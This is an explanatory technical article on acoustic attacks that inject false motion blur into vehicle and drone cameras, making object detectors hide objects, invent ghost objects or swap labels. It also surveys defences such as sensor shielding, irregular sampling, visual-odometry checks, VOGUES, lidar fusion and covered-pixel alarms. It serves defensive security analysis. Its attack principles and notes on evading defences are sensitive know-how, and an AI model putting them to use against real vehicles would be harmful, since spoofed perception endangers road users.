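Researchers measure the average case with corruption benchmarks, which apply fixed kinds of damage to ordinary test images. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied 15 kinds, including motion blur, at five strengths each. On average, the detector Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its accuracy on the simple photographs of PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO, and 33% on Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects.

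Newer detectors also lose accuracy. In *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark of surveillance scenes, the strongest motion blur cut the accuracy of RetinaNet and Deformable-DETR to roughly a third. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR steadily lost accuracy as a mixture of corruptions grew stronger.

These benchmarks measure ghosts poorly because they score detectors by average precision, which ranks the boxes for a class by confidence and is higher when correct boxes rank above false ones. A ghost that ranks below every correct box does not lower the score, whereas a missed object always does. Two detectors with the same average precision can therefore produce very different numbers of ghosts.

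Counting errors at a fixed threshold is more informative. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a version of Faster R-CNN that was trained on one collection of driving images and tested on another. At the chosen threshold, most of its errors were missed objects. The two collections differed in more than blur, but the result fits the pattern that difficult images mainly cause misses.

Swaps also occur without a search. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on images they had blurred, distorted or pixelated. As pixelation increased, the models often misclassified objects, or drew one large box around several objects they had previously separated. The paper doesn't give a rate for either error. The third premise is therefore well supported for an attacker who can search, but largely untested for accidental blur.

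### Detectors that learned from sharp photographs

The four academic detectors in the 2021 simulation were trained on COCO, which contains very few blurry images, as *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* points out. A detector learns to give empty regions low scores only from the empty regions in its training images. If nearly all of those are sharp, it may not learn to give a smeared stretch of pavement a low score. This explanation attributes ghosts and swaps to the training data, so better examples might eliminate them.

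The same study tested this and other explanations by trying remedies for five possible causes:

- The picture has lost too much detail, so software should sharpen it first.
- Blur removes more texture in one direction than in the other, so the detector should compress the picture along the streak.
- Blurred pictures differ from the training pictures, so training should include more varied images or the detector should adapt during use.
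- The boxes that mark the correct answers no longer fit the blurred objects, so researchers should correct them.
- Camera shake takes too many forms for one model, so different models should specialise in different kinds.

Correcting the boxes helped most, and specialising the detector by type of blur also helped noticeably. Sharpening the pictures solved only part of the problem. The first two changes improved the detector without restoring any of the lost detail, so some of its errors must come from a lack of suitable training.

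The importance of the boxes also casts doubt on some benchmark results. Suppose a blur smears the 40-pixel-wide hydrant 10 pixels to the right. The center of its image moves 5 pixels, so a box of the original size centered there has an IoU of 35/45 = 0.78 with the old box. COCO's standard measure averages accuracy at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The detector followed the hydrant correctly, but its box passes only six of them. The COCO benchmark by Michaelis and colleagues kept the old boxes, so part of the loss it reports under motion blur comes from the scoring.

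Training on blurred images may not remove ghosts, even if it raises average precision. That score can rise because the detector finds more real objects, while it still reports false ones. A direct test would be to train a detector on blurred street images and then repeat the search for adversarial blur against it. If the search produced high-confidence ghosts just as often, unfamiliarity with blur would be a poor explanation for them.

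Apollo's detector does little to settle the matter, because its makers have not disclosed its training data. They designed it for driving, and the search still produced ghosts in most photographs, but the detector may have been trained on many blurred street images or on almost none.

### Texture, outlines and false silhouettes

Some independent evidence also suggests that detectors respond to local patterns. Michaelis and colleagues compared how much each corruption changed the pixels with how much it harmed Faster R-CNN, and found that larger pixel changes tended to do slightly less harm. Fog and added brightness change almost every pixel but leave local structure intact, while one type of noise did drastic damage by changing only a few pixels.

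They also altered the training photographs to make their detector rely less on texture. An image-processing network gave each photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting while keeping the objects in place. When Faster R-CNN trained on both the original and the altered photographs, the share of accuracy it kept under corruption rose from 50% to 59% on COCO and from 33% to 47% on Cityscapes. Its accuracy on clean photographs fell by less than two points. None of the altered photographs contained the corruptions used in the test, so the detector can't have improved by becoming familiar with them.

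This suggests that reliance on texture causes part of the damage, though the repainted pictures also made the training data more varied, which may have helped by itself. The improvement is also an average over blur, noise, weather and other damage. In *COD10K-C*, two programs got much worse between the third and fourth levels of blur, and the paper suggests that texture stops being useful at about that point. However, camouflaged objects are an extreme case, because little besides texture sets them apart from their background.

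A detector's reliance on texture explains missed objects better than it explains ghosts. Blur removes fine texture, so a detector that relies on it loses evidence for a real object. The researchers' guesses about ghosts and odd swaps mostly concern shape, as with the red car that came to resemble a head. A detector that depended more on outlines might detect more real objects under blur but still report a person wherever the blur produced a person-like outline. The stylised-training results don't show whether the number of ghosts fell.

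It is also unclear which layers of a network the damage affects. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues argue that image damage disrupts the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, and that the errors persist through the later ones. Pathak and colleagues also found the largest disturbance in early layers, but in later layers the representations of damaged and clean pictures became more alike, so the networks seem to correct some of the disturbance. They judged this from two-dimensional maps of pixelated images, and such maps are a rough guide.

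### Transformers and larger vision networks

If reliance on purely local patterns caused these errors, networks that compare distant parts of an image should make fewer of them. Convolutional networks, which the YOLO models in the 2021 tests use, build up their analysis of an image from small neighbourhoods. Transformers combine information from distant regions in every layer or over a few successive layers.

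Pathak and colleagues compared 45 versions of six open-vocabulary detectors and found that the large transformer models kept more of their accuracy than the convolutional ones. The vision network mattered more than the other components. The clearest example is GLEE, a detector available with different vision networks. On pixelated COCO images, the version with a convolutional network kept 52% of its accuracy, while two versions with large transformers kept 69% and 85%.

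Those transformers are also bigger and deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining distant regions. Across all the models, size correlated at 0.77 with the share of accuracy kept under motion blur on COCO. Michaelis and colleagues also found that better vision networks made detectors more robust while more elaborate final stages did not, but blur was an exception to their general pattern.

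Wu (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image*, tested six open-vocabulary detectors on COCO images in which each pixel was the average of a square of neighbours. This resembles a picture out of focus more than a directional streak. The table gives mean average precision for the smallest and largest squares:

| Detector | 4 by 4 pixels | 12 by 12 pixels | Share kept |
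|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT B/32 | 18.8 | 10.2 | 54% |
| OWL-ViT B/16 | 19.0 | 9.4 | 49% |
| OWLv2 B/16 | 33.9 | 22.5 | 66% |
| OWLv2 L/14 | 35.2 | 26.0 | 74% |
| Grounding DINO | 28.7 | 15.1 | 53% |
| Detic | 19.8 | 8.7 | 44% |

The unblurred results are a less reliable baseline because both OWLv2 models scored higher with slight blur than with none. Even the best model lost a quarter of its accuracy between the two blur levels, so transformers and open vocabularies don't make a detector immune to blur. Because neither Wu nor Pathak's team searched for adversarial blurs, their results don't show how many ghost objects such a search could produce.

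### Labels for shapes that fit none

A detector with a fixed list of classes has no good label for a smear, but in many detectors the class probabilities must still add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw class scores, so scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 79%, and so do scores of 12, 10 and 10. A shape that resembles nothing on the list can therefore still receive a high probability for the closest class.

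This helps explain strange labels such as "bottle" for a car, but it doesn't explain why the detector reports an object in an empty region. Faster R-CNN has a "background" option for regions without a listed object, but the search still created ghosts in nearly all the photographs. YOLOv3 scores each class separately, so every score can be low at once, yet it still reported a ghost person with high confidence.

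A longer list of classes doesn't seem to make detectors much more robust. The COCO and LVIS datasets use the same photographs, but COCO has 80 classes and LVIS has 1,203. Pathak and colleagues found that detectors lost similar shares of their accuracy on both. They also tried mentioning the picture's low resolution in the text prompts, which made almost no difference. These tests don't count ghost objects, so adding labels such as "shadow" or "smear" to the list might still reduce the number of ghosts.

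### Which explanation fits which error

Blur may destroy the information a detector needs, produce pictures unlike those in its training, or create patterns that the detector mistakes for evidence of an object. All three can be true of the same picture, but they predict different things. If the information is gone, people should also fail to recognize the object, and more training should help little. If the pictures are unfamiliar, suitable training should reduce the errors. If the patterns are misleading, the detector should make confident errors with particular labels, and some of those errors should remain after training on blurred images.

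Lost information explains hiding better than it explains the other errors. Under a horizontal streak of 400 pixels, the 40-pixel-wide hydrant contributes at most a tenth of the light in any pixel. A person or any detector might miss it, so a miss under such strong blur is not evidence of a weakness in the detector. Ji and colleagues don't state how strong the blurs in the 2021 simulation could be, so its 100% hiding rates are hard to interpret.

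The likely explanation for a swap depends on the labels involved. When a detector labels a bus as a car, the blur may have removed the windows and edges that distinguish a bus, so the detector chooses a similar and more common class. Lost information can't easily explain why a detector would confidently label a car as a person. Either the blur created a shape that the detector associates with people, or the detector had never learned what a smeared car looks like.

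Ghosts are the best evidence that blur creates misleading patterns, because there is no real object whose features the blur could have removed. For a detector to report a ghost with high confidence, the image must contain something that it scores as evidence of an object. The detector may still score it that way because blurred images are unfamiliar, and only repeating the search after training on blurred images could separate the two explanations.

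The difference between removing evidence and supplying it also explains why hiding an object is so much easier than creating a chosen one. The hydrant's score in the earlier example was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If a blur lowers both factors to 0.6, the score falls to 0.36 and the hydrant drops below a threshold of 0.4. If a weaker blur fails to do this, a stronger one usually will. To create a person on empty pavement, a blur has to raise both the box confidence and the probability of "person" to about 0.63, or raise one of them higher if the other is lower. A stronger blur doesn't always help here, because too much blur destroys the new shape.

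The attacker has only four settings to do this, and they apply to the whole picture. An attacker who accepts any ghost object can succeed with any class in any region. Producing a ghost bus is harder because only one class counts, though it can still appear in any region.

Stop signs show the same asymmetry in reverse. They were among the classes that detectors recognised best in Pathak and colleagues' pixelated images, and the hardest ghosts for Ji's team to create. Pathak's team suggests that some objects remain recognisable because they usually appear large or alone. Another reason may be that ordinary image damage seldom removes a stop sign's colour, outline and lettering at once.

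## Defences and what each one stops

A defence can interrupt the attack at any point, from the gyroscope's casing to the software that decides whether to brake. Ji and colleagues proposed countermeasures for most of these points but tested none. Much of the other evidence comes from attacks that used projectors, displays or radio waves instead of sound, so it supports only cautious conclusions about adversarial blur.

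### Protecting the motion sensor

The simplest defence is to keep sound away from the inertial sensor. Ji and colleagues suggest surrounding the sensor with a fabric of fine metal fibres or with an acoustic metamaterial, a material whose internal structure blocks sound. A cover that lowers the sound pressure by 20 decibels reduces it to a tenth, so an attacker would need a hundred times the power or would have to move a small loudspeaker from 1 metre away to 10 centimetres.

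However, the sensor must stay rigidly attached to the camera to measure the camera's shaking, and that attachment also carries vibration. A device stuck to the housing, like the one Li and colleagues attached to a drone's gimbal, would therefore bypass most of the cover's protection.

A better filter in front of the converter would stop aliasing. A simple low-pass filter lets through a fraction

1 / √(1 + (f/f_c)²)

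of an oscillation with frequency f, where f_c is the filter's cut-off frequency. With a cut-off of 200 Hz, a 20,000 Hz oscillation shrinks to a hundredth of its size, so a false rotation of 10 degrees a second becomes 0.1. Hand shake at 5 Hz passes almost unchanged, with a delay of 0.8 milliseconds. The drawback is that only the sensor's manufacturer can add this filter, which does nothing for cameras already in use. It also can't remove the false average that appears when resonance overloads the amplifier. Preventing that takes an amplifier with a wider range.

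Irregular sampling leaves the oscillation in place but stops it from looking like steady motion. Trippel and colleagues proposed two versions in *WALNUT*. In the first, the converter delays each reading by a random amount. If the mass swings at 20,000 Hz, one swing lasts 50 microseconds, so random delays of up to 50 microseconds sample it at a random point each time. A false reading that would have stayed at 10 degrees a second now varies randomly between −10 and 10. A sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second collects 20 during a 1/50-second exposure, and their average is typically within about 1.6 degrees a second of zero. Some blur may remain, but the attacker can no longer choose its direction.

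The second version takes readings in pairs, half an oscillation apart, and averages each pair. The errors in each pair are equal and opposite, so they cancel. This works best if the designer knows the resonant frequency. With a gap of 25 microseconds, a 20,000 Hz oscillation disappears, while one at 21,000 Hz is reduced to about 8% of its size. Both versions require control over the converter's timing, which many digital sensors don't expose to software.

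Ji and colleagues also suggest using a microphone as an alarm. It would have to pick up ultrasound, and a microphone that takes 48,000 readings a second records nothing above 24,000 Hz. The alarm would have to respond to frequencies near the sensor's resonance rather than to loudness, because ordinary noise as loud as the attack signal hardly affected the phone in their tests. Even then, a nearby car's ultrasonic parking sensors might set it off. The alarm could warn the vehicle that the image may be unreliable, but it wouldn't sharpen the image.

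Software can look for false readings without a microphone. In *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues describe a detector for spoofed gyroscopes, accelerometers and magnetometers. In *Engineering Sensor Spoofing Protection into the Android Operating System*, Hershkovitz and Oren build this kind of protection into a phone's operating system. Both approaches are appealing because they need no new hardware.

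One possible check compares the gyroscope with the accelerometer's reading of gravity. If the gyroscope reports a roll of 0.5 radians a second for one second, the camera should have tilted by 29 degrees, and the accelerometer should register gravity from a different direction. But over a single exposure of 1/30 of a second, that roll corresponds to a tilt of only 1 degree, which would change the sideways reading by less than 2% of gravity. The shaking of a moving car changes the reading far more. The check should therefore work better against an attack that turns a drone's camera for seconds than against one that blurs a few frames.

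### Comparing the gyroscope with the video

The video is a second record of the camera's movement. Visual odometry calculates this movement by following corners, edges and other recognisable points from frame to frame. If most of the background slides to the left, the camera has probably turned to the right. Sound that makes a gyroscope resonate has no direct effect on this calculation, so the result should disagree with the gyroscope's reading when the motion is false.

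A stabilised camera complicates the comparison. Suppose the gyroscope reports a turn to the right of 0.5 radians a second. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and 30 frames a second, a real turn of that speed would move the background about 17 pixels to the left between frames. The stabiliser therefore shifts the image 17 pixels to the right. If the turn is real, the background in the finished video stays still, and if it is false, the background moves. The software has to subtract the correction before it compares anything:

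| Shift between frames, in pixels (left is negative) | Real turn | False turn |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the gyroscope, before correction | −17 | −17 |
| Correction by the stabiliser | +17 | +17 |
| Background in the finished video | 0 | +17 |
| Background with the correction subtracted | −17 | 0 |

In the last row, the real turn matches the gyroscope's prediction. In the false turn, the gyroscope registers movement while the background stays still. The 17-pixel difference is much larger than the error of one or two pixels expected when tracking points in a clear street scene. The check needs the position of the lens, which is also useful for combining optical and electronic stabilisation.

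This comparison fails if the false motion completes a full swing during each exposure, as in the TPatch attack by Zhu and colleagues. The gyroscope's readings then add up to zero by the next frame, and the background ends up where it started, so both measurements show no movement even though the picture is blurred. A finer check could use the individual readings during the exposure. If the stabiliser cancelled the movement they record, the frame should be sharp, so streaks across the whole background would be suspicious.

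A false acceleration is also harder to catch than a false rotation, because one camera can't distinguish a small shift past nearby objects from a large shift past distant ones. The software needs to get the distance from another source. Darkness, blank walls and a lorry that fills the view leave too few background points to follow.

On a gimbal, the mismatch is different because the motors turn the camera until the real turn cancels the false reading. The background can therefore move while the gyroscope registers almost nothing. Li and colleagues discuss visual odometry as a defence for drones, along with ways to evade it. In their bench test, they pointed a webcam at the gimbal and calculated its orientation in real time. They did this to steer the attack, but it also shows that video can supply such measurements quickly enough.

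Once the check has detected false motion, the camera can discard the frame or lock the lens in place. Locking the lens ends the attacker's control of the blur but brings back the shake that the stabiliser normally removes. This matters little on a smooth road in daylight, but on a rough road at night the detector may miss real pedestrians.

### Sharpening the picture or hardening the detector

Ji and colleagues suggest adding a second, digital stabiliser that removes blur using only the pixels. Since it doesn't use the inertial sensors, sound can't disrupt it in the same way. But different sharp scenes can blur into the same picture, so the software can only estimate which one was there. A network trained to produce sharp, plausible pictures might turn an indistinct ghost object into a clearly defined one.

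If the camera body was still, the lens movement caused the blur, so the software could calculate the streak's length and direction from the recorded lens path instead of estimating them from the picture. This only works after another check has shown that the gyroscope was wrong, because software that relied on the gyroscope would treat the lens movement as correct compensation and leave the blur alone.

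Deblurring also takes time. At 30 frames a second, the whole chain from camera to detector has 33 milliseconds per frame. Ji and colleagues warn that removing adversarial patterns in this way may reduce the speed and accuracy of detection.

Training the detector on blurred pictures avoids the extra step during driving, but the detector may still produce ghosts even if its average precision rises. In adversarial training, the developer searches for blurs that fool the current detector, adds the blurred pictures to the training set with the correct labels, and repeats the process as the detector changes. If each search takes 50 trials, the detector has to run 50 times per photograph before any training happens. Ji and colleagues expect adversarial training to make attacks harder but to make the model perform worse on other kinds of images.

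They also suggest raising the detection threshold. This is easy and makes ghosts rarer, but it is unattractive because it also makes real objects easier to hide. A threshold of 0.9 would have removed two of the three ghosts in their first trials, but the detector would also have missed the hydrant in the earlier invented example, even in a sharp picture.

A shorter exposure is more promising because it shortens the streak. Cameras already use short exposures in bright light, so this would help at dusk and at night, but a short exposure then leaves the picture dark and noisy.

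### Checking objects over time

Even if a blurred frame gets through, the objects in it may not behave like real ones. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres a second towards a person standing still 20 metres ahead. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 85 pixels high, and one second later, at 10 metres, 170 pixels high. If the "person" is still 85 pixels high, they must have moved away at 10 metres a second, which is sprinting speed. In *PhyScout*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) check for contradictions across space and time to detect sensor spoofing while the vehicle is running. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) also reason about consistency in *PhySense*, which they tested on recorded data and in real driving.

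*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) uses a second network to find the parts of objects, such as a car's wheels, bumpers and roof or a person's head, torso and limbs. It draws a box around each set of parts and tries to match it to a box of the same class from the detector or tracker, requiring an IoU of at least 0.5. Any unmatched box triggers an alert. If a car's label changes to "person", for example, neither the "person" box nor the box around the car's parts has a match. Another network then checks that the parts move plausibly from frame to frame.

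In physical tests, VOGUES detected all 32 attacks on pedestrians and 63 of 69 on vehicles. The attacks used a projector and a large display to change an object's label or move its track. Most of the missed attacks were on distant vehicles in the dark. The false-alarm rate was 1.78% on driving samples and 2.98% on surveillance samples. (The paper also gives an overall rate of 3.29%, which is higher than both, so the three figures can't all be right.) If a driving sample is one of BDD100K's 40-second clips, 1.78% means about 1.6 false alarms per hour. Since attacks are rare, nearly every alert would be false, so the system can't simply brake each time. Muller and colleagues suggest that a car drive more cautiously after one alert and hand control to a human after several in a row.

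The VOGUES paper states that its defence "cannot detect object creation attacks", which include ghosts, because a created object can look realistic even to people. That is true of a projected pedestrian, whose image has a head and legs. It is less clearly true of ghosts caused by blur. A "person" detected on smeared pavement might have no recognisable limbs, in which case the matching step should raise an alert. But blur affects the whole picture and could also disrupt the network that finds object parts. Some of the defence's false alarms occurred because natural motion blur made the detector lose an object whose parts the parts network could still find. These cases were not a test of blur attacks, but they suggest that moderate blur doesn't disable both networks at once.

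Muller and colleagues also compared VOGUES with three other systems on digital attacks that relabelled stop signs as pedestrians. One was PercepGuard, which *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), by much of the same team, introduced. The rates are in per cent:

| System | What it checks | Swaps detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOGUES | whether the object has the right parts | 98.48 | 1.78 |
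| PercepGuard | whether its movement fits its label | 99 | 5 |
| SCEME | whether it fits its surroundings | 81.67 | 8.33 |
| KEMLP | whether it satisfies rules about its class | 93.75 | 0 |

These checks would fail on different swaps. PercepGuard should flag a car labelled "person" that travels at 50 kilometres an hour, but it would miss a hydrant labelled "person", because a person standing still doesn't move either. VOGUES should catch the hydrant because it has no limbs. Both could miss a swap between a bus and a truck, since the two vehicles move alike and share many parts, though this swap also has the least effect on how the attacked car drives.

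VOGUES was also too slow on a laptop to check every frame of ordinary video, processing 23 frames a second when the video runs at 30. A car's computer may be faster, but it has to run other programs too.

A higher frame rate can help without extra software. Li and colleagues found that their tracking attack became weaker at 60 frames a second, especially against trackers that compare appearance. A given turn of the gimbal moves the picture half as far between frames as it would at 30 frames a second, so the stranger is less likely to land where the tracker predicts the owner will be. That result is weak evidence about ghosts and swaps, because the attack hardly blurred the picture. Shooting at 60 frames a second helps against blur only by limiting each exposure to 1/60 of a second.

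### Asking a second kind of sensor

A ghost object on empty pavement produces no lidar echo, so lidar data can contradict the camera's detection. Ji and colleagues recommend combining cameras with lidar or radar because an attacker would then have to spoof several sensors at once.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two sensors' detections. If it accepts an object only when both sensors detect it, it rejects the camera's ghost, but it also drops a real pedestrian whom the blur has hidden from the camera. If it accepts an object that either sensor detects, it keeps both the pedestrian and the ghost. Even without an attacker, if each sensor independently misses 5% of pedestrians, the software misses 9.75% of them when it requires both detections and 0.25% when it requires only one.

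Category swaps are harder to detect with lidar than ghost objects are. A hydrant reflects laser pulses whether the camera's label is "hydrant" or "person", so checking that an object is present does not reveal the swap. The software would need to recognise the object's shape from the lidar points, and a small, distant object returns few of them. Ordinary lidar also cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one.

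In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested what happens if camera and lidar data both contain the same false object. They simulated the attack rather than building it, by pasting a car or a pedestrian into the camera images of 400 KITTI street scenes and adding a matching cluster of points to the lidar data, 20 to 40 metres ahead. A trial succeeded if the detection system reported the right class at the intended place with a confidence above 0.5. This happened in 342 scenes (85.5%), with success rates of 88% for false cars and 83% for false pedestrians.

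The result shows that agreement between sensors does not prove that an object exists. However, the 85.5% figure is easy to misread as a measure of risk, because the false objects were copies of real cars and pedestrians from other scenes. The test therefore mostly measures how often the system recognises a realistic object, and a better detector would have made the attack look more successful. The camera's contribution is also unclear. The system relied on PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar points, and one of the paper's pictures shows a phantom pedestrian appearing after lidar points were injected. Altering only one sensor in the same scenes would show whether the system was comparing the two at all.

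Matching the two sensors would be considerably harder for an attacker using sound than in this simulation. The false lidar points have to coincide with the camera's ghost in both place and time, and a lidar like KITTI's completes a scan every tenth of a second. Blur produces ghosts where the street happens to contain suitable shapes, and in the road test by Ji and colleagues they appeared in only 17% to 76% of frames. Fusion with lidar therefore still looks like one of the better defences against ghosts made by blur, provided that the software doesn't let the camera override the lidar.

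### An alarm that blur does not trigger

Some defences that protect a camera well have no effect on false motion. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with attackers who use radio waves to disturb the signals between an image sensor and its processor, which can change pixel values and fill the picture with coloured stripes. These attacks are hard to detect because almost any pixel value could be a genuine part of the scene.

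Many image sensors have a few pixels under an opaque cover, which the camera uses to determine what black looks like. Their readings should contain only a little noise, regardless of the scene. Radio interference affects them as well, so the software raises an alarm when a covered pixel exceeds a threshold. To escape detection, the attacker has to stay below it in every disturbed row. If the chance of this is q in one row, and the rows are independent, the chance over r rows is

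q^r

Even with q = 0.9, an attacker who disturbs 50 rows escapes only 0.5% of the time.

In laboratory tests, the method reached an equal error rate as low as 2.7%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it missed 2.7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.7% of normal images. It needs no new hardware and little computing, so it costs less than nearly every other defence in this section.

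Monitoring the covered pixels would not detect an attack that uses sound. A needless correction moves the scene's light across the image sensor, but the covered pixels receive no light before or after the movement. Their readings therefore stay the same, and the alarm would not sound even if the detector labelled a hydrant as a person. Conversely, a gravity check would not detect an attacker who changes pixels by radio without disturbing the gyroscope.
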